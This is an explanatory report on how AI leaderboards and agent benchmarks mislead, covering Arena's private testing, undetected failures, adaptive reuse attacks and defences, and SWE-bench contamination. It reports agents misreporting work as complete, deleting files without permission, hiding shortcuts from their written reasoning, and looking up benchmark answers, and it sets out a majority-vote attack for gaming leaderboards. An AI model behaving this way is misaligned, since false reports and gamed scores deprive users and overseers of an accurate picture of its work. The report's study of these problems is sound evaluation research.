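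Users of live leaderboards repeat old questions as well as asking new ones, so these leaderboards resist this less than they are supposed to. In Cohere's data, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came back word for word in January 2025, so a provider with one month's prompts has already seen some of the next month's test.

### What Arena changed

Arena denied having an unstated policy or favouring large labs. It had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and it said that any provider could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed. It had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025. But it also promised to state explicitly that providers may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier rules were not entirely clear. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs.

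Arena's rules still let providers test several unreleased versions of a model and receive the results privately, according to both *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) and the later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. A provider can withdraw an unreleased model mid-test, but nobody can stop the test of a public one. If a provider releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. In its reply, Arena had proposed requiring 2,000 fresh votes, and only when a provider had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The rule now applies to every model tested anonymously before release, but no longer specifies a number of votes.

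Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. This addresses another of Singh and colleagues' complaints, that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's rating is based on the prompts people submitted before it was retired. In a small simulation with four models, retiring one while the mix of tasks was changing altered the order of all four. Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' two main recommendations on private testing, to publish every score and to limit the number of versions, for example to three at a time, so someone reading the leaderboard still can't tell how many versions a provider tried.

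### How many hidden versions can a lead withstand?

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden versions a provider could have tried before luck becomes a plausible explanation for its lead on a leaderboard. Their method doesn't require knowing how many versions the provider actually tried. It adapts an idea from the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who in 1979 calculated how many unpublished null results it would take to overturn a published finding.

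Their main example is the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. The model led the rival it was compared with by 2.61 standard errors. A version no better than the rival would show a lead at least that large about 0.45% of the time. If the provider tried *k* versions, the chance that at least one would show such a lead is at most *k* × 0.45%, which is about 5%, the usual significance threshold, for 11 versions.

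That is the worst case, because versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. Under Yang and Chen's illustrative assumptions about this similarity, the lead can withstand 13 to 17 versions. It could withstand 27, the number Meta tested on Arena, only if every pair of versions had a score correlation of at least 0.69. Allowing for errors in the estimates raises this minimum to 0.85, which is higher than Yang and Chen found in any of the public model families they measured on comparable scores. Nobody outside the provider can check which correlation applies.

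Hidden versions hardly matter for most of the leaderboard. Yang and Chen examined 394 leads between neighbouring models from different providers and found that 391 were too small to be statistically significant even if nobody had hidden anything. They suggest that leaderboards ask each provider for the number of candidates and for evidence that it fixed the list before seeing any scores. Their calculation does not cover a provider that builds new versions in response to earlier scores.

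### Failures that nobody notices

Suppose every vendor published everything. The logs would still leave out the failures that passed as successes. If the checks never reject good work, then

recorded failure rate = true failure rate × chance of detection.

Suppose agent A fails on 10% of tasks and the company's checks catch half of its failures, so its log shows a 5% failure rate. Agent B fails on 12%, but its failures are harder to spot and the checks catch only a quarter of them, so its log shows 3%. The company picks B because its logged rate is lower. In the next thousand tasks, B will fail 120 times, compared with 100 for A, and 90 of B's failures will go unnoticed, compared with 50 of A's.

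Longer logs make this mistake more likely. With 200 tasks each, luck will sometimes put A ahead, and the company will choose B about five times in six. With 2,000, it will choose B almost every time. A larger sample estimates the recorded rate more precisely, but the recorded rate is the wrong quantity to measure.

An agent's recorded failure rate is its true failure rate times the chance that a failure is detected, so selecting the lowest recorded rate favors both agents that fail less and agents whose failures are harder to detect. Halving the chance of detection lowers the recorded rate as much as halving the number of failures. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the shrinkage formula then gives *r*, the share of an agent's apparent advantage that is real on average. If detection varies from agent to agent as much as true failure rates do, in proportional terms, and the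 two are unrelated, *r* is one half, so on average half of the winner's apparent advantage on the logarithmic scale comes from failures that are harder to detect.

Developers who fix the failures they can see have a similar effect on a single agent. An agent might fail obviously on 6% of tasks and subtly on another 4%, with checks that catch every obvious failure but only one in ten subtle ones. Its true failure rate is 10%, but its recorded rate is 6.4%. If the developer then fixes every obvious failure, the true rate falls to 4% and the recorded rate to 0.4%. The true rate was about one and a half times the recorded rate before the fix, and is ten times the recorded rate afterward.

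An agent can improve its record without improving its work. If it stops and reports that it couldn't finish, a failure is recorded every time. If it hands in something plausible, a failure is recorded only when somebody checks. Suppose an agent can't do 10% of its tasks and users catch a third of the false completions. Switching from honest reports to false ones would cut its recorded failure rate from 10% to 3.3%. Training on the record can produce this switch without anybody intending it. Google reported in October 2026 that when a training run accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts less openly and took a larger share of them without mentioning them.

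In ordinary use, agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present the result as complete. Arena, which launched a leaderboard for agents in June 2026, calls this "Bluffing" and found it less common than openly incomplete work but more consequential. The leaderboard's original signals included whether users clicked approve or disapprove and whether they praised the agent or complained. A user who believes a bluff may well click approve, which records the failure as a success.

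Automatic checks also make errors. Another of Arena's signals measured how quickly agents recovered from failed commands. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the rules for detecting these failures sometimes missed errors in piped commands, which pass one program's output to the next. They also counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures. With false alarms, the recorded failure rate becomes *fd* + (1 − *f*)*a*, where *f* is the true failure rate, *d* is the chance of detecting a failure and *a* is the share of good work that the check wrongly rejects. In October 2026, Arena replaced the rules with an AI judge that assesses the purpose and outcome of each command. Arena also changed the scoring to count failures per command, and many models' positions shifted.

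The same month, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks working with agents and trying to break them, and several agents reported a task as complete when the system's state showed it wasn't. A log built from the agents' own reports would have listed those tasks as successes.

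Logs can also omit some kinds of failure. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested three agents on 12 realistic tasks, such as customer support, and graded both whether they did the job and whether they leaked data. None of the agents was both fully correct and fully safe in every scenario. An agent that answers a customer's question but includes someone else's details would still get credit in a log of completed tasks.

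Catalogues of incidents have the same limitation. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. These cases show that such behaviour occurs, but they can't establish how often, because the list contains only incidents that somebody discovered and reported.

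The chance of detection depends on the customer as well as the agent. A vendor whose customers are busy or inexperienced will receive fewer complaints about the same work, and most of the agent-written pull requests described earlier had no recorded review. If the company knew the chance of detection for each agent, it could divide each recorded failure rate by that chance to recover the true rates of 10% and 12%. The company would have to estimate the chance by auditing a sample of the tasks marked as successes, which include all the missing failures.

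## Do hidden test tasks wear out when they are used again and again?

Auditing every new version of every agent would be expensive, so suppose the company also builds a hidden test of 500 tasks with reliable checks and never shows the tasks to vendors. An agent's first score on this test is a fair estimate of its reliability. But vendors then use their scores to revise their agents, have them tested on the same tasks again, and repeat the process. This is called adaptive reuse. It differs from contamination because the tasks stay secret. Each score still reveals a little about those particular tasks, so a vendor who collects enough scores can end up with an agent that does better on them but no better on anything else.

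### Raising a score without seeing the test

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that works even for someone who knows nothing about the subject of the test. Suppose a test has 500 yes/no items, and the leaderboard reports the share that each submission gets right. A slightly stronger version of their attack goes like this:

1. Fill in 50 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every item, and submit them all. Their scores will typically be about 2.2 points above or below 50%.
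2. Take each sheet that scored below half and flip all its answers. A sheet with 240 correct answers becomes a sheet with 260.
3. For each item, choose the answer that most of the 50 sheets now give. Submit the result as a 51st entry.

After the flipping, the average sheet scores 51.8%, hardly better than guessing. But the sheets make their mistakes independently, so a majority vote is right more often than a typical single sheet. Each item gets an average of 25.9 correct votes out of 50, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the majority is right about 60% of the time. On 500 new items, the same procedure would score 50%, because the sheets contain only guesses. In their own version, Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring sheets instead of flipping them, which leaves about half as many votes and gives a score of about 57%.

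Blum and Hardt prove that the attacker's gain grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test items. In the version with flipping, the gain is roughly (1/π) × √(*k*/*n*) until it becomes large. The table compares this gain with that from keeping the best of the random sheets.

| Random sheets submitted | Expected score of the best sheet | Expected score of the majority vote | Either one on new items |
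|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| 50 | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| 200 | 56% | 69% | 50% |
| 500 | 57% | 79% | 50% |

Only the winner's curse raises the best sheet's score, and that effect grows very slowly as candidates are added. The majority vote combines the luck in all the sheets, so its score keeps rising fast enough that it would look like real progress on a leaderboard.

### Why the usual error bounds fail

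The standard guarantee for test scores is Hoeffding's inequality. If a developer chooses an entry without using the test, the chance that its score on *n* items differs from its true value by more than *ε* is at most 2 exp(−2*ε*²*n*). For *k* such entries, the chance that any of them is that far off is at most *k* times as large. With 51 entries and 500 items, the chance that any score is off by more than ten points is less than 0.5%. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that machine-learning test sets usually have at least 10,000 items, so entries chosen without using the test give little cause for concern.

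Yet the majority vote is off by about ten points on average. The attacker built the vote from 50 earlier scores, which depended on the test items, so the vote is not independent of the test and the inequality doesn't apply.

Counting every entry the developer might have submitted, under every possible sequence of scores, still gives a valid bound. On 500 items a score can take 501 values, so *k* submissions allow up to 501*ᵏ* sequences. Multiplying the bound by this number instead of by *k* gives an error that grows like √(*k*/*n*), apart from a logarithmic factor. The majority vote is therefore close to the worst that anyone can do to an ordinary leaderboard. Organizers can therefore protect a leaderboard by allowing fewer possible sequences of feedback.

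### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence does this by reporting only clear improvements:

1. Compute the new entry's score on the hidden items.
2. If it beats the participant's best published score by more than a margin *η*, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again. The participant learns only that the new entry was not clearly better.

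Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the published score can improve only about 1/*η* times, however many entries someone submits. A larger margin leaks less information but makes the published scores coarser. With the best margin, the published score is very likely to be within order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) of the true score of the best entry so far. This error depends on the number of submissions, *k*, only through its logarithm. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than order √(log *k*/*n*). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrows the gap with a randomised version whose error shrinks like 1/*n*^0.4.

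The Ladder has to be accurate only about the best entry so far, which is much easier than scoring every entry accurately. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than *n*² questions when each question may depend on earlier answers.

For a test the size of the company's, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. With 50 submissions and 500 items, the proof ensures only that the published score is within about 40 points of the truth, at 95% confidence. The Ladder does far better in experiments. Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 items, using a variant of the Ladder that automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the best one. An ordinary leaderboard's error grew quickly, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of *k* random entries.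 Each new record makes the next one harder to set, so among 50 random entries only four or five would beat all the previous ones by any margin.

Blum and Hardt also applied this variant to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests. It changed the ranking little, reordering a few entries in the top ten and leaving the first four places alone. The protection depends on recognising who is submitting. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

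### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a defence that can answer questions about any entry, including those that set no record. It assumes that the developer also has a set of practice tasks. For each entry, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the entry's average score on the practice tasks and on the hidden tasks.
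2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold *T* plus some random noise, return the practice average. The developer learns only that the hidden tasks roughly agree with it.
3. If they differ by more, return the hidden average with fresh noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget *B*.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

The noise provides differential privacy, which means that replacing any single task barely changes how likely each possible set of answers is. An entry built from these answers therefore can't depend much on any one hidden task.

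Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *β*, every answer is within a tolerance *τ* of the truth as long as fewer than *B* entries have overfitted the practice tasks. Answering *m* questions requires a number of hidden tasks, *n*, of order √*B* · ln(*m*/*β*)/*τ*², ignoring a further logarithmic factor. The total number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with *n*. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) names the method's main limit as the number of overfitted entries it can handle, which is only about *n*².

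For 50 questions, a tolerance of ten points and 95% confidence, the proof again requires a very large number of hidden tasks, about 1.3 million even with a budget of one. No agent benchmark is close to that size, so for agents the algorithm is a sensible way to release less information, but it shouldn't be relied on for guarantees.

### Reassuring evidence from older benchmarks

In theory, reuse can do enough damage to have made the most popular tests in machine learning useless years ago. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether this had happened to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had been using for almost a decade. They built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was lower on the new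 test sets than on the originals, by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points for ImageNet.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and the pattern of losses fits that explanation better than severe overfitting. Models that owed their scores to years of tuning on the old images should have lost the most on new ones, but the best models lost the least. On ImageNet, AlexNet, a famous early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the ranking hardly changed. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest candidate images, they reproduced the original ImageNet scores almost exactly.

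Because their new images differed in difficulty from the old ones, they could not isolate the effect of reuse. Kaggle competitions come closer because they usually divide the hidden items at random into a public part, which determines the scores shown during the contest, and a private part, which determines the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

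In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within two points and about as often negative as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, but their test sets were very small or their split wasn't random. Among the top tenth of submissions, which should have been the most closely adapted to the public items, public scores overstated accuracy by about a point in one of the four largest competitions and understated it by about as much in another. Statistical tests found more small discrepancies than chance alone would produce, especially near the top, so some mild overfitting probably occurred.

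The largest of these competitions had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public items. On a yes/no test of that size, a single attacker making all the submissions could have gained about 12 points by majority vote. Roelofs and colleagues saw little sign of overfitting in the actual competition, even among the best entries. Competitors trying to solve the problem evidently used their feedback very differently from how an attacker would.

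A more recent experiment also found little harm. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. They compared choosing each model's training settings on a separate validation set, as textbooks recommend, with choosing them on the test set. Test-set tuning inflated the scores, but often by less than other sources of noise, and the ranking stayed nearly the same when every model was tuned this way. Tuning only some models on the test set gives them an unfair advantage. They cite a 2026 study in which a single model tuned on the test set climbed into the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting drug properties.

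However, they drew the 30 settings for each run at random and then picked the best, without using early scores to design later attempts. Their experiment therefore measures something close to the winner's curse, and is weaker evidence about a developer who studies each result before making the next change. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined earlier studies of automated searches and found no sign in about 60% of runs that continued tuning had led to a worse choice on new data.

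Extending optimism about test reuse to agents is risky for two reasons, and the simpler one is that agent benchmarks are small. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive reuse. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and some of the agent benchmarks described earlier have 50.

### More criteria, more ways to be best

The other difference is that agents compete on several criteria. Blum and Hardt suggested that reuse often does little harm because developers who respond only when a new entry clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection can fail when entries can be best in more than one way.

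Suppose a leaderboard lists each agent's failure rate and its cost, both on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. The first agent scores 0.1 on failures and 0.9 on cost, the second scores 0.4 on both, and the third scores 0.9 on failures and 0.1 on cost. If the two scores are averaged with equal weight, the second agent beats the first by 0.1. For a buyer who cares only about cost, the third beats the second by 0.3. Each new agent is a clear improvement for some buyer, so a leaderboard that serves every buyer has to release information about each one. A leaderboard that used only the equal weighting would not have to release anything about the third agent, because it does worse than the second on that average.

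Allouah and Duchi calculate how many hidden items a leaderboard needs if it must accurately report the best score so far under any weighting of the criteria. For a fixed level of accuracy, the answer depends on the number of criteria, *d*, and the number of submissions, *k*:

- If *d* is fixed, at three for example, the required test size grows like log *k*. More criteria mean a larger constant, which can increase exponentially with *d*.
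- Once *d* reaches some constant multiple of log *k*, the required size grows like √*k*, as it would if the leaderboard had to give an accurate score for every entry.

Increasing the number of submissions, *k*, from 100 to 10,000 doubles log *k* but multiplies √*k* by ten. The required test size grows at these rates with the best possible reporting method. An ordinary leaderboard that publishes every exact score needs a test size proportional to *k* to limit the majority-vote attack. Publishing only the name of an approximately best entry, without its score, doesn't avoid the √*k* requirement.

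Allouah and Duchi also give a version of the Ladder for several criteria. It records a new entry only if the entry clearly improves on the best result so far under at least one allowed weighting of those criteria, and it adds noise to whatever it records.

### An attack on four language-model benchmarks

To test whether this matters outside the theory, Allouah and Duchi adapted the majority-vote attack to real benchmark results. Their attacker uses two existing models and a router, a program that decides which model answers each prompt. The router follows a random rule, so the attacker can easily make thousands of variants without knowing the test questions.

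An example with two agents shows how this produces a misleading score. Suppose each agent succeeds on 400 of the company's 500 hidden tasks, with both succeeding on 350 and each succeeding alone on another 50. A router that picks an agent at random for each task will score about 80%, varying by chance on the 100 tasks where only one agent succeeds. Now suppose a vendor submits 50 such routers, reverses every choice in those that score below 80%, and builds a final router that follows the majority's choice on each task. The final router will choose correctly on about 71 of those 100 tasks and score about 84%, but it will still succeed on 80% of new tasks. This assumes that each agent gets the same result whenever it repeats a task.

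Allouah and Duchi split each benchmark into a part the attacker could test on repeatedly and a part held out until the end. They compared two kinds of feedback. With a single score, the attacker saw a result only when a router set a new overall record. With several criteria, the attacker saw a router's separate task scores unless an earlier entry was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. They counted a false winner whenever the final router came first against the benchmark's genuine models on the reused part but not on the held-out part. The table gives the results of 250 trials on each benchmark.

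| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | False winners, several criteria | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router did not rank first on the held-out items in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, its average rank was 1.3 on the reused items and 5.7 on the held-out items.

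The amount of feedback explains much of the difference. On HELM Capabilities, the attacker with several criteria received results for about 1,000 random routers on average, and the attacker with a single score for about two. When a router had to improve by more than half a point under some weighting, the false-winner rate there fell to 66.8%, compared with 8.4% when the same margin applied to a single score. A larger margin helps more, up to a point, but also hides real improvements.

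These rates come from a deliberate attack with 32,768 submissions (2,048 on LiveBench). The attacker started from two strong models and sometimes faced little competition, with only seven genuine models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The experiment shows a vulnerability, but Allouah and Duchi leave open how often it affects ordinary development. The Kaggle results don't show this either, because those contestants were competing on one score.

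### Agents scored on success, cost and safety

Ordinary agent development can overfit a hidden test even when nobody is trying to game it. Suppose an agent is 80% reliable, and its developer tries 50 changes to its prompts and tools, none of which affects its true reliability. Each change makes the agent behave differently on a random 5% of tasks, and it still has an 80% chance of succeeding on each of them. If the developer keeps every change that raises the score on the company's 500 hidden tasks, the score will rise from 80% to about 87%. If the developer keeps only changes that raise the score by at least two standard errors, it will reach about 81%, but the developer will also reject most real improvements of less than one percentage point.

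In practice, some changes do improve an agent, and a developer with good ideas will gain more from them than from luck. This may be the main reason the older benchmarks stayed reliable. The risk is greater for an agent that already has most of the obvious improvements, because a larger share of its further score gains will be noise.

Suppose the company scores agents on success, cost and safety together, and chance errors in the three are independent. A useless change has a 2.3% chance of appearing at least two standard errors better on a single score that the company fixed in advance. The chance of it appearing that much better on at least one of the three criteria is 6.7%. If the developer can choose any weighting after seeing the results, the chance rises to about 10%. Out of 50 useless changes, about five would then appear to be improvements, compared with about one under the fixed score.

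With three criteria, the company is still in the more favourable case of Allouah and Duchi's theory, where the required test size grows like log *k*, but the constant could be large. On a scale from 0 to 1 with a margin of 0.05, there can be at most 21 successive leaders on a single score and 61 on three separate rankings. If buyers can combine the criteria in any proportion, the simplest bound is 9,261, which is probably far too high but doesn't rule out a large leak of information. In practice there may also be more than three criteria, because "safety" often covers several tests and vendors may see success rates for each type of task.

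The company can limit this by deciding, before the first submission, how much success, cost and safety each count, and by reporting only clear improvements in the combined score. Buyers with different priorities would then lose information they could reasonably want. A compromise is to give vendors only the combined score while they are revising their agents, and release the separate results once they have finished. Replacing used tasks with new ones would also help, since luck on the old tasks doesn't carry over.

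## Does a good record carry over to other work?

Suppose the company has dealt with luck, missing failures and worn-out tasks, and one agent scores 94% on every run of the test. That score could still be a poor guide to how the agent will do at the company. The answers may have been in its training data (contamination). Its developer may have concentrated on the kinds of task in the test at the expense of others (specialisation). Or the company's work may differ from the test.

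New tasks help to tell contamination from specialisation. If an agent's score is contaminated, the agent does worse on any task the model hasn't seen, even one of the same kind. A specialised agent does well on new tasks of the recorded kind and worse on other kinds. New tasks can't separate specialisation from an ordinary mismatch, which produces the same scores but would exist even if no developer knew about the test.

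Agents that do well on one kind of task can do much worse on another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of industrial-maintenance tasks, all in the same format, on which agents passed 84.1% of those about bearings but only 42.7% of those about motors. When the requests were as vague as those of real machine operators, the pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6%.

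A drop in success on other work is a Goodhart effect only if agents differ in how much they lose, because choosing the top score then favours agents that happen to suit the test. If every agent lost the same amount, the record would overstate the success of an agent picked at random just as much. Suppose the 20 agents average 90% on the logged kind of task and 80% on the company's own work, with a standard deviation of two points on each and a correlation of 0.5 between them. Even if the logs are long enough to remove all luck, the top agent will be 3.7 points above average in its log and only 1.9 points above average at the company. Its success rate drops from about 94% to about 82%. Ten of those 12 points would affect any agent, while the other two come from selection and wouldn't shrink with longer logs.

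### Memorised fixes in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is unusually exposed to contamination because its 500 issues come from public code repositories, which also contain the original fixes. An agent gets the description of an issue and the code from before the fix, and its change must pass two sets of tests that it never sees. One set checks that the rest of the program still works. The other checks the fix, using tests that the original programmers wrote for their own solution.

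OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, made the case for retiring the benchmark. OpenAI had created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping the 500 that looked fair. For the new audit, it took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

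- In 49, the tests demanded particular details of the implementation. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct fix under any other name failed.
- In 26, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

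The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, but the 82 problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no agent could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, after rising only six points in six months.

An agent that has memorized the original fix can pass even an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests need a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Some of the 31 successes could have been good guesses, but if memory explained them all, it would account for 6.2 points of the model's score, compared with the 0.9 points that Xu and colleagues attribute to luck in the leaders' scores.

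To look for memorised answers more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the set. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to draw out details, and a second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of original fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

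OpenAI published examples of memorised problems but no count for each model. The examples establish contamination in all three models, but not how much it raised their scores. OpenAI's conclusion that further gains no longer reflect meaningful improvement goes somewhat beyond this evidence. Still, a test with so many unfair problems and leaked answers is clearly a bad way to choose among agents that score around 80%.

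### The successor's problems

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The same kind of questioning had revealed less contamination in that benchmark, and no model had recited a complete fix. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

OpenAI retracted the recommendation later in 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes an independent audit of the full set in which 15–24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable, some because their tests required the exact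 class names the original programmers had used.

The best model's pass rate is suspiciously high. If agents always failed broken tasks, no agent could have scored above 72.6% by the AI-assisted count, or 65.9% by the engineers' count. The best model scored higher, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks on the first count and 105 on the second. Tests that let incomplete fixes through account for at most 30 of the 56 and 69 of the 105. The rest, at least 26 tasks on the first count and 36 on the second, have other faults, such as tests that enforce unstated details. The model could have passed these by guessing the maintainers' habits or by remembering what they did.

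Agents can also find the answers during a test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task. Neither skill helps a user whose bug nobody has fixed yet.

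### Why a published test encourages specialisation

Developers usually know what kinds of task a benchmark contains, even when the individual tasks are kept perfectly secret. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, models their use of this knowledge as a game. An evaluator wants an agent that does well across all the tasks that matter, weighted by their importance, but has only some of those tasks to test it on. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and award scores. The developer then builds whichever agent it expects to score best, and the evaluator runs the test.

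Suppose a company tests agents on a fixed, published list of bug-fixing tasks but also needs security reviews. Let *x* be an agent's skill at bug fixing and *y* its skill at security, and suppose the developer's budget limits it to *x*² + *y*² ≤ 1. Only *x* counts on the test, so the developer chooses *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. If the company needs both skills equally, this agent is worth 0.50 to it. An agent with 0.71 on each skill would be worth 0.71 but would score lower on the test.

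Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published list of tasks can guarantee the best agent when the evaluator lacks some of the tasks that matter. Their proof adds an important unlisted task that calls for a different agent from the one the list rewards. The theorem therefore describes the worst case. If training on bug fixing also made agents better at security, a fixed list that left out security might do little harm.

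Testing agents on tasks drawn at random from a private collection changes the vendor's incentives. If the company scores each agent on one such task, and the vendor thinks bug fixing and security are equally likely to come up, the vendor's best choice is 0.71 on each. The company doesn't need to own any security tasks, as long as the vendor believes it might. This only works if the vendor knows about the missing skills and expects to be tested on them.

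How well it works depends on how closely the vendor's beliefs match what the company needs. Let *B* be the most that the choice of agent can change the score on any one task. Let *D* be the total variation distance between the vendor's beliefs and the tasks' real importance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. Truong and colleagues prove that the company loses at most 4*BD* compared with having the best possible agent. The bound is loose. In the two-skill example, a vendor who expects bug fixing 60% of the time has *D* = 0.1, so the bound is 0.4, but the actual loss is 0.014.

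A score based on one task is too noisy to be useful, so the company would draw several tasks each round, but that also shows the vendor more of the collection. If the vendor starts with correct beliefs and has seen *m* tasks in total, the bound on the company's loss becomes

4*B* × *m*/(*m* + |*F*|),

where |*F*| is the number of tasks that exist. The formula treats the vendor's initial beliefs as worth |*F*| observations, so a vendor with less confidence in them would learn faster.

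The loss can never exceed *B*, because it is an average of differences that are each at most *B*. The bound reaches *B* when *m* = |*F*|/3 and gives no information from then on. If there are 400 tasks and 20 are drawn per round, this happens in the seventh round, by which time the vendor may have specialised heavily or hardly at all.

Replacing used tasks with new ones of the same kinds prevents memorisation, but the vendor still learns which kinds to expect and can specialise in them. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator can undo most of the resulting harm by changing the mix, for example by adding the kinds of task on which users report failures. They simulated this with 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, sorted by the eight skills involved. The evaluator at first knew only four of the skills. The harm from specialisation peaked and then declined when the evaluator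 corrected the mix. Otherwise it kept growing, and it grew faster when each round revealed more tasks.

Their formula for the best number of tasks per round is less practical. It minimises the sum of the score's variance and a bound on the harm from specialisation. For 400 tasks, a pass rate of about 80% and an evaluator that corrects a tenth of its mix each round, the formula gives roughly three tasks per round. The resulting score would have a standard error of about 24 points, which is too large to distinguish between good agents.

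The simulation assumes that a gain in one skill costs something in another, so it can't show how often this happens in real training. A student project summarised by Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues provides some direct evidence from small models. The students trained a model to memorise the tool descriptions for an industrial benchmark, and it scored 0.65 on a measure of tool use, compared with 0.47 for a baseline that had the descriptions in its prompt. But it kept only 79.8% of its original accuracy on general multiple-choice questions, and a second model trained the same way kept 61.3%. Large developers train on much more varied data, so their models probably lose less.

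### A competition with public and hidden tasks

A direct way to see whether a record carries over is to rank agents on one set of tasks and test them again on another. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 2025 industrial-maintenance competition that did this. Teams built agents to diagnose faults and plan repairs in equipment such as chillers, all using the same underlying model. In the planning track they could change how the agent planned, and in the execution track they could change how it carried out a plan. Teams improved their entries on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios about other types of equipment.

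The table compares the results. A rank correlation of 1 means the entries are in the same order in both sets, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.03% | 54.55% |
| Average hidden score | 42.73% | 53.15% |
| Rank correlation | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Approximate 95% interval | 0.36 to 0.87 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

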